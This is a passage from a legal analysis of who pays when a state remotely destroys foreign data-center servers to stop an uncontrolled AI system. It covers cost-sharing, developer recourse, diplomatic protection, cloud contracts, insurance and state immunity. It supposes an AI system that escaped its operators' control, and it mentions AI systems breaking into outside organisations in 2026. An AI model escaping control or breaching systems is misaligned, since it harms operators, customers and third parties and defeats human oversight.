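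That rule is much harder to apply in practice. States will disagree about how much danger each of them faced, and no general rule seems to oblige the other nine to contribute. If A waits for them to promise their shares, the danger may grow. For example, if the expected harm rises by $30 million a day, five days of talks would add $150 million, which is more than the servers were worth. If A acts first and asks for money later, the other states have already received the benefit and can say that they were never at risk. The states would have to agree on the shares in advance, possibly through a pooled fund.

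The example also probably overstates how sensitive governments are to money. A minister who expects a national blackout is unlikely to hesitate over $100 million, especially since taxpayers would pay it. The risk of delay is more serious for a poor state, or for a data center worth many billions.

Rich states create the opposite problem, because they could afford to buy their way out of their obligations, as Slovakia warned in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. They would also pay too little, because the $100 million price of the servers does not cover the affront to B's sovereignty or the harm to patients who relied on C's health agency. A state that pays should therefore still have to meet the conditions in Article 25. Even a generous offer should not excuse A from calling B's government first if there is time.

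### Should the host state pay?

B has some responsibility for what happens on its territory. It regulates the data center, and it could require operators to monitor their machines for uncontrolled AI systems. It can also spread the loss across its taxpayers, who can bear it more easily than one operator. And B may have benefited from the takedown as much as anyone, since the AI system was running inside its borders.

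But in the invented case B did nothing wrong and did not choose the takedown. If B has to pay simply because it hosted the servers, A can protect itself at the expense of an innocent state, the outcome that worried the International Law Commission. Host states would also have more reason to resist a takedown or deny that an AI system was present. If B ignored a clear warning, its share of the loss should rise, for reasons similar to those for reducing reparation when a victim contributes to its own injury.

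The fairest reason to ask B for money is that the takedown protected B too. If B was among the ten states in the example and faced the same danger as the others, its share would be $10 million. B could also compensate its operator immediately and then seek reimbursement from A and the other states, which would help the operator replace its machines without waiting for the governments to agree.

### Recovering the money from the AI developer

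There are good reasons to make the developer pay in the end, since it made the AI system, hoped to profit from it, and could probably have prevented the loss of control more cheaply than anyone else. But it is a poor choice to pay first, because a lawsuit can take years and the operator needs new servers now. The developer may also have taken every reasonable precaution, or somebody else may have altered the system after its release. It would be sensible for A to pay first and then try to recover the money from the developer, which lawyers call recourse.

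A needs a legal claim to do this. The operator and its customers may have claims against the developer under national law, and A could pay them in return for a transfer of those claims. Section 255 of the German Civil Code lets someone who must pay damages for the loss of a thing require the owner to transfer any claims against third parties based on ownership of that thing. A should not rely on such a rule, since it would probably be paying without admitting that it had to. It should write the transfer into the settlement and make sure that claimants cannot collect twice for the same loss.

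The developer's first defence will probably be that A, not the AI system, wrecked the servers. A can reply that drastic action by a government is a foreseeable result of losing control of a dangerous system. That reply is more convincing for the 350 occupied servers than for any neighbouring server that A could have spared.

Tran (2026) describes other obstacles in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*. AI systems are opaque, and many companies may have helped to build and deploy them, so it is hard to prove who was negligent or what caused the harm. A may have made this harder by destroying the machines that held the evidence. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. If the chatbot gives inaccurate health information, the local company's liability may be relatively clear, but the American developer's responsibility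 is unsettled. A would face the same uncertainty if a company in B had modified a public model before losing control of it.

A court would also have to decide whether it has jurisdiction and which country's law applies. The developer might be in A, the servers are in B, and one of the victims is in C. These questions can be difficult even in small cases. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but the claim did not go ahead.

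Lawmakers have removed some of these obstacles, though mostly for other claimants. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims involving software easier to prove, but it compensates only individuals, not a company that lost its servers. The EU did not adopt a separate proposal on AI liability. Even a successful claim is worth little if the developer cannot pay. Tran reports that insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbot errors, but these are very different from insurance against a government takedown.

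Recourse should be easiest if the developer is based in A, because A could pass a law in advance requiring developers to reimburse the cost of emergency action. But B is also most likely in this case to argue that A contributed to the danger by supervising the developer badly. If B wins that argument, A loses its defence and owes full reparation, although it might still recover some of it from the developer.

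OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that their systems were involved in breaches of outside organizations in 2026, so the victims at least knew which company to ask for compensation. It is unclear whether either company has paid any of them, and a private settlement might remain confidential. A settlement would be a limited precedent for A in any case, because the AI systems themselves broke in during those incidents, whereas A would be asking a developer to pay for damage that A had chosen to cause.

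## How operators, customers and third states can bring claims between states

Companies and public bodies bear most of the loss from a takedown, but they usually cannot claim it from A under international law. Only states can bring cases before the ICJ, and only against other states. An operator or a cloud customer can try suing in a national court or persuade a government to take up its claim against A, a process known as diplomatic protection.

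The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006) set out the rules. They are not a treaty, and some of them go further than existing customary law. They rest on the traditional idea that a state that injures a foreigner also injures that person's own state. The Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel wrote this in 1758, and the ICJ's predecessor adopted it in 1924. The Commission called the idea a fiction and an exaggeration, but it still has practical effects. The right to bring the claim belongs to the injured person's state, so that state decides what happens to the claim.

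Diplomatic protection requires a wrongful act, so B can use it only for losses that A's plea doesn't excuse. For other losses, B may only be able to ask A to agree to a payment, and the two governments can then choose whose losses the payment covers. They would probably still follow the formal rules fairly closely, because A won't want to pay B for a company's losses if another state might also raise them.

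### Which state can claim for the operator

Under Article 9 of the 2006 text, a company normally has the nationality of the state under whose law it was incorporated. B can therefore claim for an operator incorporated in B, but it cannot claim for a foreign operator just because the data center is on B's territory.

The article makes an exception for companies with little connection to the state where they were incorporated. Another state can claim instead, but only if the company is controlled by that state's nationals or other foreigners, does no substantial business where it was incorporated, and has both its management and its financial control in that other state. If an operator incorporated in a small island state is managed from one country and financially controlled from another, only the island state can claim. That may leave the operator without help, since a state with such weak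 links to a company will seldom want to protect it.

Ownership can be complicated even within one building, because some customers rent space and install their own machines. Suppose the 500 ruined servers belonged to three companies:

- The operator, incorporated in B but owned by a parent company in state D, had 300, worth $60 million.
- A firm incorporated in C had 120, worth $24 million.
- A firm incorporated in A had the other 80, worth $16 million.

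B can claim for the operator and C for its own firm. The third firm is a national of A, so ordinarily no state can exercise diplomatic protection for it, and it has to rely on A's law.

Companies from a few powerful countries run data centers around the world, so whether they operate through subsidiaries or branches could matter a great deal. If a cloud company from state A runs the data center through a subsidiary incorporated in state B, B can claim for the subsidiary even though the profits go to A. If the company runs it as a branch, B has no separate company to claim for.

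B keeps its own claim for the breach of its sovereignty, whoever owned the servers. It might argue that this injury includes all the destruction on its territory and ask for the full $100 million. A would reply that this bypasses the nationality rules, and would probably be right, at least about the market value of foreign companies' machines.

The operator must also keep its nationality from the date of the injury until B officially presents the claim. Selling its shares does not normally change its nationality, but reincorporating in another country makes it a new legal person. B loses its right to claim if the operator takes A's nationality after B has presented the claim. The operator's lawyers should check these rules before any reorganization. If the operator ceases to exist, B can still claim for it, but must prove that the takedown was the cause.

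### Parent companies and lenders

The parent company in D may have lost most of the value of its investment. D usually can't claim for that loss because of the ICJ's 1970 decision in *Barcelona Traction*. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada. The court held that the right to claim for the company belonged to Canada. An act that infringes only a company's rights creates no responsibility toward its shareholders, even if it harms their interests.

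The court also had practical reasons. Large companies have shareholders in many countries, and a single injury could produce claims from each of those countries. People who invest through a foreign company accept the risk that its government may choose not to act.

The International Law Commission allowed two exceptions. The first applies if the company has ceased to exist for a reason unrelated to the injury; insolvency or paralysis is not enough. The second applies if the company has the nationality of the state that injured it, and that state required it to incorporate there before it could do business. Neither exception helps D with the operator, which still exists and has B's nationality. The second might help D with the firm from A that lost 80 servers, if the firm's shareholders are in D and A required them to set up a local company.

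In the International Court of Justice's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2007), Guinea tried to widen these exceptions. It brought a claim against the Democratic Republic of the Congo for Diallo, a Guinean businessman, and argued that it could also protect his two Congolese companies "by substitution". The court accepted the claim for Diallo's direct rights as a shareholder but refused the one on behalf of the companies. *Diallo and the Draft Articles* (2007) describes this result as in line with *Barcelona Traction*. The dispute had begun over debts owed to the two companies, but in 2012 the court awarded Guinea only $95,000, for Diallo's own mistreatment and lost belongings.

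A shareholder's direct rights include receiving a declared dividend, voting at meetings and sharing in what remains when the company closes. Destroying servers lowers the value of the shares, but shareholders keep their right to vote. D has a better claim if the parent owned the machines and leased them to the operator, since A would then have destroyed the parent's property. A legal adviser should therefore check the purchase records to see who owned the machines before studying the chart of the corporate group.

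Lenders are in a less certain position. The Commission found no clear authority on whether a state can protect investors other than shareholders, such as lenders, but saw no good reason in principle why it should not. A bank that lent money against the servers might therefore have an arguable claim, but A would have to avoid paying both the bank and the operator for the same machine.

The parent might also look for an investment treaty that lets it claim against A directly. Such treaties can set aside the ordinary rules on nationality and local courts, but they usually protect only investments in the territory of the state being sued. The data center is in B, so a treaty between A and D probably wouldn't help.

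### Cloud customers

Most cloud customers own no hardware in the data center. They have a contract with the operator, which the operator fails to perform when A disables the servers. A will argue that it infringed only the operator's rights and that the customers merely suffered the consequences. *Barcelona Traction* supports this argument by analogy, because the court accepted that one wrong can harm two parties while infringing the rights of only one.

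How far the analogy goes should depend on what A did. If A only interrupted the service, the customer's claim is weak, because its losses came from the shutdown of someone else's machines. If A erased the customer's files, the customer can argue that A destroyed something belonging to the customer, especially if national law gives it rights in the contents, such as copyright. The claim is even stronger if A copied confidential files and kept them, because the customer, not the operator, suffers the loss of secrecy.

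A tribunal would probably use national law to determine what rights the customer had, as the ICJ did for companies and shareholders. National laws differ on whether anyone can own data as such, so two customers with the same loss could get different results.

A customer without an injury of its own may still recover something indirectly. If the operator has to compensate its customers for the failed service, that payment adds to the operator's loss, and B can arguably include it in the claim against A. That would give A a reason to oppose separate claims for the same customers.

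### Going to A's courts first

Before B can claim for the operator, the operator normally has to exhaust the local remedies available in A's legal system. This gives A a chance to put things right itself. In *ELSI* (1989), an American claim against Italy, the ICJ required only that the essence of the claim had been pursued in the local courts as far as local law allowed, without success. One owner's lawsuit may also satisfy the rule for others if it raised the substance of their claims.

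The rule doesn't apply to injuries that B suffered directly. B's case would probably mix direct injury with injury to its companies, and a tribunal would have to decide which predominates. The ICJ treated the seizure of American diplomats in Tehran as a direct injury to the United States, although the hostages had suffered too. In *ELSI* it took the opposite view because alleged damage to two American companies "colours and pervades" the claim. B's claim looks direct if B mainly wants a declaration that A violated its sovereignty, but not if it mainly wants $60 million for the operator. B may do better to present the two claims separately.

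Article 15(c) may make the lawsuit unnecessary because it excuses a victim who had no "relevant connection" with the responsible state at the date of injury. It is fair to expect people who choose to live or do business in a foreign country to use its courts, but not someone who stayed at home and suffered harm from abroad. The Commission gave the examples of radioactive fallout, a fallen space object, and an aircraft shot down while flying over another state's territory. An operator in B whose servers A disabled remotely is in a very similar position.

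This exception is fair, but it isn't firmly established. Governments argued for something like it in two ICJ cases in the 1950s, *Norwegian Loans* and *Aerial Incident*, but the court didn't decide the point in either case. Other tribunals have applied the local remedies rule even though the victim had no voluntary link with the state. B should therefore make sure the operator meets filing deadlines in A's courts, even if Article 15(c) seems to apply.

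A will also look for a connection between itself and the claimant. The operator may have an office in A or sell services there, but the connection must relate to the injury. An operator with a sales office in A has not accepted that A's courts should judge what A does to the operator's machines in B. A has a slightly better argument against a customer whose contract sends all disputes to A's courts, but that customer agreed only to sue its supplier there, not A's cyber agency.

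B could rely on other exceptions. The operator doesn't have to sue if A's courts have no jurisdiction or offer no reasonable possibility of effective redress, which may be true if A's law shields its cyber agency from review. The operator isn't excused just because the case would be expensive or difficult to win. A can also waive the rule, but B should get the waiver in writing because the court in *ELSI* refused to infer one from silence.

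### When the government doesn't want to claim

None of this helps the operator if B decides not to pursue the claim. In *Barcelona Traction* the ICJ called the state the "sole judge" of whether to protect its national, how far, and for how long. B may drop the claim for reasons unrelated to the servers, such as a trade negotiation with A, or because it was privately relieved that A took the servers down.

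Article 19 of the 2006 text recommends that states give due consideration to protecting their nationals, especially after a significant injury, and pass on to them any compensation received, after reasonable deductions. Neither recommendation is binding under international law, though B's own law may give the operator more protection. The International Law Commission saw some support for a limited duty to protect victims of serious human rights violations, but a loss of servers would rarely count as such a violation.

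If B wants to claim, it should tell A early, because a state that knows of a breach and stays silent can eventually lose its claim. The International Law Commission did not require written notice. In a dispute over phosphate mining, the ICJ allowed Nauru's claim against Australia even though Nauru took about 14 years to contest Australia's position in writing. Nauru had raised the matter orally in the meantime. B and C shouldn't count on a court accepting a similar delay, and a short letter reserving their rights takes little effort.

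### What C has to show

C's health agency is part of the state, so damage to its property is normally a direct injury and C doesn't need to go to A's courts. C's difficulty is that suffering a loss is not enough. Under Article 42 of the Articles on State Responsibility, C is an injured state only if:

- A breached an obligation that it owed to C individually; or
- A breached an obligation that it owed to a group of states or to the international community as a whole, and the breach specially affected C.

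The Commission's example of the second possibility is pollution of the high seas, which breaches a duty owed to many states but injures those whose beaches or fisheries it spoils. C cannot use this route for A's breach of B's territorial sovereignty, because A owed that duty to B.

The simplest basis for a claim would be a treaty between A and C that protected each other's public data. Without one, C could argue that A interfered with C's government functions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that such interference can violate sovereignty, and lists deleting data that a government needs to deliver social services among its examples. A would reply that the servers were in B, that it was aiming at an AI system, and that it may not have known the agency's records were there. The manual isn't binding, and a tribunal seems unlikely to extend C's sovereignty to every commercial server on which C stores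 a file.

Estonia has tried to address part of this problem by treaty. It keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg, and a 2017 agreement gives the premises protection similar to that of an embassy. But the agreement binds only the two countries, so it would not give Estonia a treaty claim against another state that disabled the data center from outside.

C's position therefore depends on whether A owed it an obligation. If A did, the same rules on payment apply as for B. If not, A didn't need the plea of necessity toward C, and C has no legal claim. This is harsh on C, which may be far worse off than B.

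### Who counts as a "State directly affected"

C might try to avoid this problem by relying on the commentary to Article 27(b), which refers to the loss of "any State directly affected" rather than of an "injured State", and later to agreement with "any affected States". Read literally, these words could cover any state that suffered an immediate loss, whether or not A owed it anything.

The narrower reading seems better. Article 27 applies when a state relies on a defence, and A needs a defence only toward a state that it owed an obligation. The Commission also had a good reason to avoid the word "injured", because the Articles use it for the victim of a wrongful act. C can cite the Commission's worry about shifting the cost onto "an innocent third State", but that phrase may mean a state that did not cause the emergency, like B in the invented case. Still, C loses nothing by using the broader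 reading in negotiations, where A may care more about its reputation than about the exact limits of Article 27.

The word "directly" could also narrow B's claim. In the law of diplomatic protection, a state is injured directly when another state harms the state itself, and indirectly when the harm is to its nationals. If the 2001 commentary used the word in this sense, Article 27(b) would cover a server belonging to B's government but not one belonging to the operator. A could then argue that it doesn't even have to discuss most of the $100 million.

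That argument is probably wrong. The Commission would have done very little for innocent states if it had left out private property. Under the traditional legal fiction, an injury to B's company is also an injury to B. The word "directly" more naturally excludes distant economic effects, such as lower tax revenue in a state whose companies traded with the operator. A and B can avoid the argument by listing the losses their agreement covers.

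### Choosing a way to settle

| Method | Who has to agree | Whose losses it can cover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The states concerned | Anyone's | A can refuse |
| ICJ | A and the claiming state, in advance or afterwards | The state's own and those of its nationals | A may not have accepted jurisdiction |
| Arbitration | The same states | Whatever the agreement allows | The states must agree on the questions and the arbitrators |
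| Claims commission | Usually the states, though the Security Council can impose one | States, companies and individuals | Cost, and finding money for the awards |
| Lump-sum settlement | A and each receiving state | The receiving state's own and those it agrees to settle | Owners depend on their government to pass the money on |

States can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance under Article 36(2) of its Statute, but many have not. Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that currently does so, and some of the other four are among the states most capable of a takedown abroad. The court also has little experience with compensation. The International Law Commission noted in 2024 that the court awarded it only once in the twentieth century, in *Corfu Channel*, and has dealt with the subject in three cases since.

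Claims commissions can hear many kinds of claimants in one process. *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (Giorgetti, 2025) argues that this flexibility is their main advantage. Giorgetti is vice-chair of the board of Ukraine's damage register, so she has a stake in the idea, but the record she describes is impressive. The UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, received over 2.7 million claims and awarded more than $52 billion to over 1.5 million claimants. To handle so many claims, commissions have used statistical sampling and paid modest fixed sums for small claims.

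A claims commission would suit a takedown that cut off thousands of small customers, because it could pay each a fixed amount per day of downtime and examine only the larger claims individually. It would be excessive if one operator had 300 ruined servers, because two accountants and a negotiator could probably agree on a figure.

Awards also need a source of funding. A share of Iraq's oil sales paid for the awards of the UN Compensation Commission, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981, had a fund drawn from frozen Iranian assets. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission had no fund. It awarded about $161 million to Eritrea, $174 million to Ethiopia and $2 million to Eritrean nationals, and Giorgetti reports that these awards remain unpaid.

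Ukraine's compensation arrangements treat recording, deciding and paying claims as separate steps. In 2023 the Council of Europe, a European human rights organization, set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which records claims but cannot award compensation. The register has 43 categories of claim, and by August 2025 it had received over 25,000 claims arising from Russia's invasion. In December 2025 states opened a convention for signature in The Hague to create a claims commission, which could start work only after enough states had ratified the convention. The money to pay awards has to be found separately.

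B and C could copy the first step, a joint register, even if A refuses to take part. The register would preserve invoices, logs and lists of lost files while the evidence is fresh, and would not require a ruling on whether A broke the law. If A later agrees to a commission, it will want the founding text to state that payment implies no breach, because all the bodies Giorgetti describes were designed for wrongful acts.

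A lump-sum settlement is simpler because A makes one payment to B, and B divides it among the victims. A gets certainty and doesn't have to examine each server, and B can pay its operator quickly. The Iran-United States tribunal had 2,884 claims from individuals for less than $250,000 each, and the two governments resolved 2,361 of them with a single payment.

The owners take most of the risk, because B may accept too little in return for some other favour from A, or keep part of the money. A also takes some risk, because B can normally give up only its own claims and those it is entitled to bring. A settlement with B doesn't bind C, so A could pay B in full and still face a claim for the 120 servers that belonged to C's firm.

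### Payments without admitting liability

A can also pay *ex gratia*, meaning voluntarily and without accepting a legal duty to pay. Two payments by the United States are the best-known examples. In July 1988 an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Gulf after mistaking it for a military aircraft, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the ICJ. The governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims. The usual breakdown is $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was part of a $131.8 million settlement that also covered unrelated claims.

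In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called the bombing a mistake. According to the figures usually given, it agreed to pay $4.5 million for the deaths and injuries and, in a separate agreement, $28 million for the damage to the embassy. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage that protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings in China.

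B can use these cases to show that a powerful state may pay substantial sums without conceding that it broke the law. But because the United States denied legal liability, they are not evidence that customary law requires A to pay. Both cases also involved armed force and mistakes about the target, whereas A would argue that it deliberately disabled the right servers because it had no other choice. B also cannot use the sums to value its own claim, because most of the money went to the families of people who had died, and the $28 million for the embassy was a negotiated figure for a diplomatic building.

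The Belgrade settlement may be more useful for how China and the United States arranged it. They agreed on compensation for the victims within about three months and left compensation for the buildings until December. A and B could similarly pay the operator's urgent costs first and argue about lost data later. China and the United States also settled each other's claims, which could help if A says that B ignored a warning and B says that A wrecked too many machines.

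## Contracts, insurance and national courts

A settlement between A and B could take years, but the operator needs new machines now and its customers need their services back within days. Until the governments settle, contracts and insurance policies determine who bears the losses. Customers will probably bear most of their own losses, because cloud providers rarely promise to pay for an outage that a government causes. The operator's insurer may also refuse to pay. The operator and its customers can try suing A in a national court, but few courts are likely to hear the case.

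### What cloud contracts promise

Large cloud providers usually promise a certain level of availability and, if they miss it, give the customer a service credit, a discount on its bill. Amazon Web Services, for example, aims to keep its virtual servers in a region available 99.99% of the time, and credits a full month's charges if availability falls below 95%. Thirty days offline would fall below that threshold, but the promise excludes outages from causes outside Amazon's reasonable control.

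Amazon's standard customer agreement lists "acts or orders of government" among those causes, alongside war and terrorism. Microsoft's terms mention the actions of government bodies, and Google's excuse any circumstances beyond a party's reasonable control. None of these terms is limited to the provider's own government, so a takedown by A seems to fit all three.

Even when a provider is liable, these terms generally limit what it owes to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. Suppose a firm in B pays $5,000 a month and loses $400,000 of business while its servers are offline. The credit would be at most $5,000 and damages at most $60,000, and the firm may get neither. Amazon's agreement also makes customers responsible for backing up their content. A large customer such as C's health agency may have negotiated better terms, so its lawyers should check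 the signed contract before relying on the standard ones.

These limits also affect the claim between states. If B claims only what the operator owes its customers, it will recover a small part of the customers' losses and will have to claim the rest separately.

### When a provider had to pay for lost data

A fire at the French provider OVHcloud in Strasbourg on 10 March 2021 was the best test of such terms. BEA-RI, the French office that investigates industrial accidents, traced it to the rooms that held the batteries and backup power equipment. The fire destroyed one building and damaged another. According to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*, rescuers also had to cut the power to two neighboring data centers, and most services took three to four weeks to return. Data Center Dynamics' *Fire could cost OVHcloud 105 million, IPO filing reveals*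 put the number of affected customers at about 65,000. As in the invented case, some machines were ruined and many working ones were offline for weeks.

Whether OVHcloud had to pay depended mainly on what the customer had bought. Adomos had rented two servers without a backup service, and in June 2022 the commercial court in Lille held that OVHcloud was not liable for Adomos's loss. France Bati Courtage, which ran websites for a network of home-renovation brokers, had paid for automatic backups. OVHcloud had promised to keep them physically isolated from the main server, but it kept them in the same building, and the fire destroyed both.

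OVHcloud relied on a clause that excused it for fires, war, sabotage and terrorism, among other things. The Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole struck out the clause in its *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023* (2023). The court reasoned that customers need a backup only when something goes wrong, so a provider that is excused whenever something goes wrong has promised nothing. It also struck out the liability cap, which would have limited the award to six months' fees, or €1,800.48. A slide presentation by the Barreau de Paris (2023), the Paris bar association, cites the ruling as an example of French law against significantly unbalanced terms in contracts the customer could not negotiate.

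The company had claimed almost €6.5 million. The court awarded €94,102, including €38,530 for one month's lost gross margin, the largest item. It rejected the claim for losses in 2022 and 2023 as uncertain, and it awarded nothing for repair work that the company supported only with an estimate. Customers seeking compensation after a takedown should therefore keep their invoices.

The same court awarded about €150,000 to another customer, Bluepad, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OVHcloud ordered to pay €250k to two customers who lost data*. Bluepad's main and backup servers were supposed to be in different buildings, and OVHcloud's management console showed that they were, but both were in the one that burned down. Data Center Dynamics' *A poor argument in court won't help your recovery from disaster* explains that OVHcloud called the location a "simple internal reference". The judges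 held that it was a contract term that OVHcloud could not change without Bluepad's agreement.

OVHcloud appealed against both rulings. In April 2025, according to BTW Media, the Court of Appeal in Douai agreed that OVHcloud had breached its contract with France Bati Courtage and that the fire did not excuse the breach. But it restored the liability cap and reduced the award to €1,800.48, less than 2% of what France Bati Courtage had won in Lille. It also rejected the company's complaint that OVHcloud should have kept the services in geographically isolated places.

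After a takedown, a provider has a better excuse than OVHcloud had, because a provider cannot stop a foreign government, whereas it can protect a data center from fire by installing sprinklers. But under French law the excuse also depends on whether appropriate measures could have avoided the effects of the event, and a backup in another country would have saved the data. If the operator in B sold remote backups but kept every copy in the same data center, a French court would probably hold it liable, up to the cap. If it only rented out servers, it would probably owe nothing.

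French courts can set aside a liability cap if the provider was grossly at fault. The Lille court did not find gross fault, even though the building had no automatic fire extinguishing system, because the law did not require one and nobody had shown that its absence contributed to the destruction. An operator that knew an uncontrolled AI system was running on its machines and kept quiet about it would be much more likely to lose the cap.

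### Which insurance policy applies

The operator will probably have separate policies for property and cyber risks, and their limits can be very different. OVHcloud (2025) announced property insurance of up to €500 million per claim from January 2026. It covers physical damage to insured property from fire, explosion, electrical damage, theft, natural events and other causes, as well as extra operating costs. OVHcloud's cover for professional liability and cyber risks is limited to €20 million per claim and per insurance period.

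An operator with similar policies would claim under the larger policy if A burned out its servers, but might have to rely on the smaller one if A only erased them. If A cut the network link, the operator might have no property claim, because nothing would be physically damaged. Some policies also cover income lost when an authority closes off a building, but usually only if insured damage to a neighbouring property led to the closure.

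| What A did | Property policy | Cyber policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the network link | Probably no cover without physical damage | May cover lost income, if the policy includes outages of outside networks |
| Erased storage | Often excludes lost data | Usually the best chance of recovering restoration costs |
| Seized machines | A loss of property, but often excluded as seizure by a public authority | Little or no cover for hardware |
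| Destroyed servers | Physical damage, but several exclusions may apply | Often excludes hardware, though some policies cover replacement |

### Government action and war

The standard American commercial property form excludes "seizure or destruction of property by order of governmental authority". It makes an exception for property destroyed to stop a fire from spreading, if the policy covers the fire. A takedown is also meant to prevent wider damage, but the exception applies only to fires, so it doesn't help the operator.

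The operator can argue that "governmental authority" means a body with legal power over the property, which A's cyber agency lacks in B. This argument is reasonable, and courts often read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. The argument is weaker if A acted under an order valid under its own law, since the exclusion doesn't specify whose law counts.

Insurers may also rely on war exclusions. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which several Western governments blamed on Russia, damaged thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck. Its property insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. A New Jersey appeals court ruled against them in 2023, reading the exclusion to require some connection with military action. The remaining parties settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court ruled. Under the appeals court's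 interpretation, such an exclusion would not cover a takedown by A's police or civilian cyber agency outside any armed conflict.

Cyber insurers have since written more specific exclusions. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's of London required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude losses from certain state-backed cyberattacks. The model clauses that Lloyd's insurers published apply to a state's use of a computer system to disrupt or destroy information in another state. They apply regardless of the state's motive, so they can exclude losses from an emergency measure to protect the public as well as losses from sabotage.

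The broadest version excludes every operation of this kind, while narrower versions exclude only those that form part of a war or seriously harm a state's essential services or security. Under a narrower clause, the operator might keep its cover if the takedown only inconvenienced some firms in B, but lose it if the outage crippled public health services in C. The operator's insurance may therefore be least reliable when the takedown does the most harm.

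These exclusions are usually hard to apply because the insurer has to show that a state was behind the attack. A removes that difficulty when it pleads necessity, since it has to admit that it carried out the takedown. That admission helps B bring a claim, but it may also give the operator's insurer a reason not to pay. The operator should ask for cover that expressly includes emergency action by foreign governments, although insurers may not offer it at an acceptable price.

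### When the insurer takes over the claim

An insurer that pays can normally take over the insured company's claim against whoever caused the loss, a process called subrogation. Suppose the operator's 300 ruined servers were worth $60 million, and its insurer pays $55 million after a $5 million deductible. The insurer can then pursue A for $55 million, while the operator keeps its claim for the remaining $5 million.

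Subrogation gives the insurer no better claim than the operator had. If A's plea of necessity succeeds and A has no duty to pay, the insurer cannot recover anything from A. Like the operator, the insurer must also overcome state immunity if it sues A. If the insurer and the operator are incorporated in different states, their governments may disagree about which can take up the claim. It would be simpler for B to claim the full loss in the operator's name and let the operator and the insurer divide the money.

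Settling early is also risky for the operator. If it accepts $5 million from A and gives up all its claims, it may destroy the insurer's right to recover the other $55 million, and the insurer may demand its payout back. A should ask for releases from both the operator and the insurer, or it may have to pay for the same servers twice.

A may object to reimbursing insurers because they accepted the risk in return for premiums. That argument normally fails in a claim for wrongful conduct, since the victim's insurance is not meant to benefit the wrongdoer. It has more force when A is paying voluntarily and the money is limited. In that case, A and B could reasonably pay uninsured customers first.

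The operator may also face higher premiums or struggle to renew its cover. After the Strasbourg fire, OVHcloud found it extremely difficult to insure its French sites, and its insurers imposed special conditions for several years. Its property premium for 2026 fell by about 59% after it completed a fire prevention plan. An operator will find it much harder to show its insurer that no foreign government will disable its servers again than to show that it has installed new sprinklers.

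### Suing A in the host state's courts

If neither a contract nor insurance covers the loss, the operator could sue A in B's courts, but it would have to overcome state immunity, the rule that one state's courts generally do not judge another state's official acts. Many countries make an exception for injury or damage done on their territory, but they disagree about whether it covers damage done remotely from abroad.

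American law favours A. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his online activity. The court of appeals in Washington, D.C. upheld Ethiopia's immunity. The American exception to immunity applies only if the whole wrong takes place in the United States. The court held that this requirement was not met because Ethiopia's agents had planned and launched the operation from abroad, even though the man opened the infected email attachment in Maryland.

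If A acted from its own territory to disable a data center in the United States, the operator would probably lose for the same reason. A could also rely on a separate protection for discretionary official decisions, which would seem to cover a decision to carry out an emergency takedown.

The UK Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)* (2026), decided on 27 July. By three votes to two, it held that Bahrain had no immunity from a claim by two Bahraini activists living in Britain. They alleged that Bahrain's agents had put spyware on their computers and that discovering it had caused them psychiatric harm. The agents were probably outside Britain, and the server that ran the spyware was in Bahrain. The court decided the point on assumed facts, so the activists still have to prove their case.

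The judges disagreed about where a hacker acts. The State Immunity Act 1978 removes immunity for certain harm "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". The majority held that someone who hacks a computer in Britain from abroad acts in Britain, and compared this to setting off an explosion there with a remote-controlled drone. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if the effects appear in Britain almost at once.

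The judges also disagreed about the European Convention on State Immunity, which Britain had joined. Its exception to immunity applies only if the person who caused the harm was in the country at the time. The majority concluded that Parliament had deliberately left this condition out of the 1978 Act. Lord Leggatt replied that customary international law requires the condition, and that there was "not a single instance" of state practice supporting a wider exception. The majority did not finally decide what customary law requires, but saw a reasonable basis for Britain's approach.

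The ruling matters for takedowns because the exception also covers damage to property. According to Peters & Peters' *The dangers of fishing on the tweed*, the ruling means that a state risks a civil suit if it does such damage by an act in another state's territory. If B were the United Kingdom, the operator could probably sue A over the 300 ruined servers even if nobody from A had entered the country.

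The operator would have more trouble recovering its other losses, because the Act requires damage to "tangible" property. A burned-out server qualifies, but an erased database may not, unless the court accepts that erasing a disk damages it. Downtime alone would almost certainly not qualify. The exception also depends on where A acted, so C's health agency could not use a similar law in C to sue over servers in B.

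A could gain immunity in Britain by sending soldiers. The 1978 Act does not apply to what foreign armed forces do while in the country. Older judge-made rules apply instead, and these protect a state's sovereign acts. A soldier who smashed a server in London might therefore expose A to less legal risk than an official who disabled it from abroad. The result is strange, especially since the soldier's presence makes the violation of British sovereignty more obvious.

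If B's courts follow the British approach, A will probably complain that B has violated A's immunity. Under Lord Leggatt's view of customary law, A would be right, and B would owe A reparation. B's government should consider this before it encourages the operator to sue, because B would weaken its own claim if it breached international law in trying to enforce it.

Even if the operator wins, it may not be able to collect. States have a separate immunity from enforcement, which usually protects embassies, military equipment and other property in public use, so the operator would have to find commercial property belonging to A. A judgment may still be useful because it establishes the amount of the loss and puts some pressure on A to settle.

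### Suing A at home

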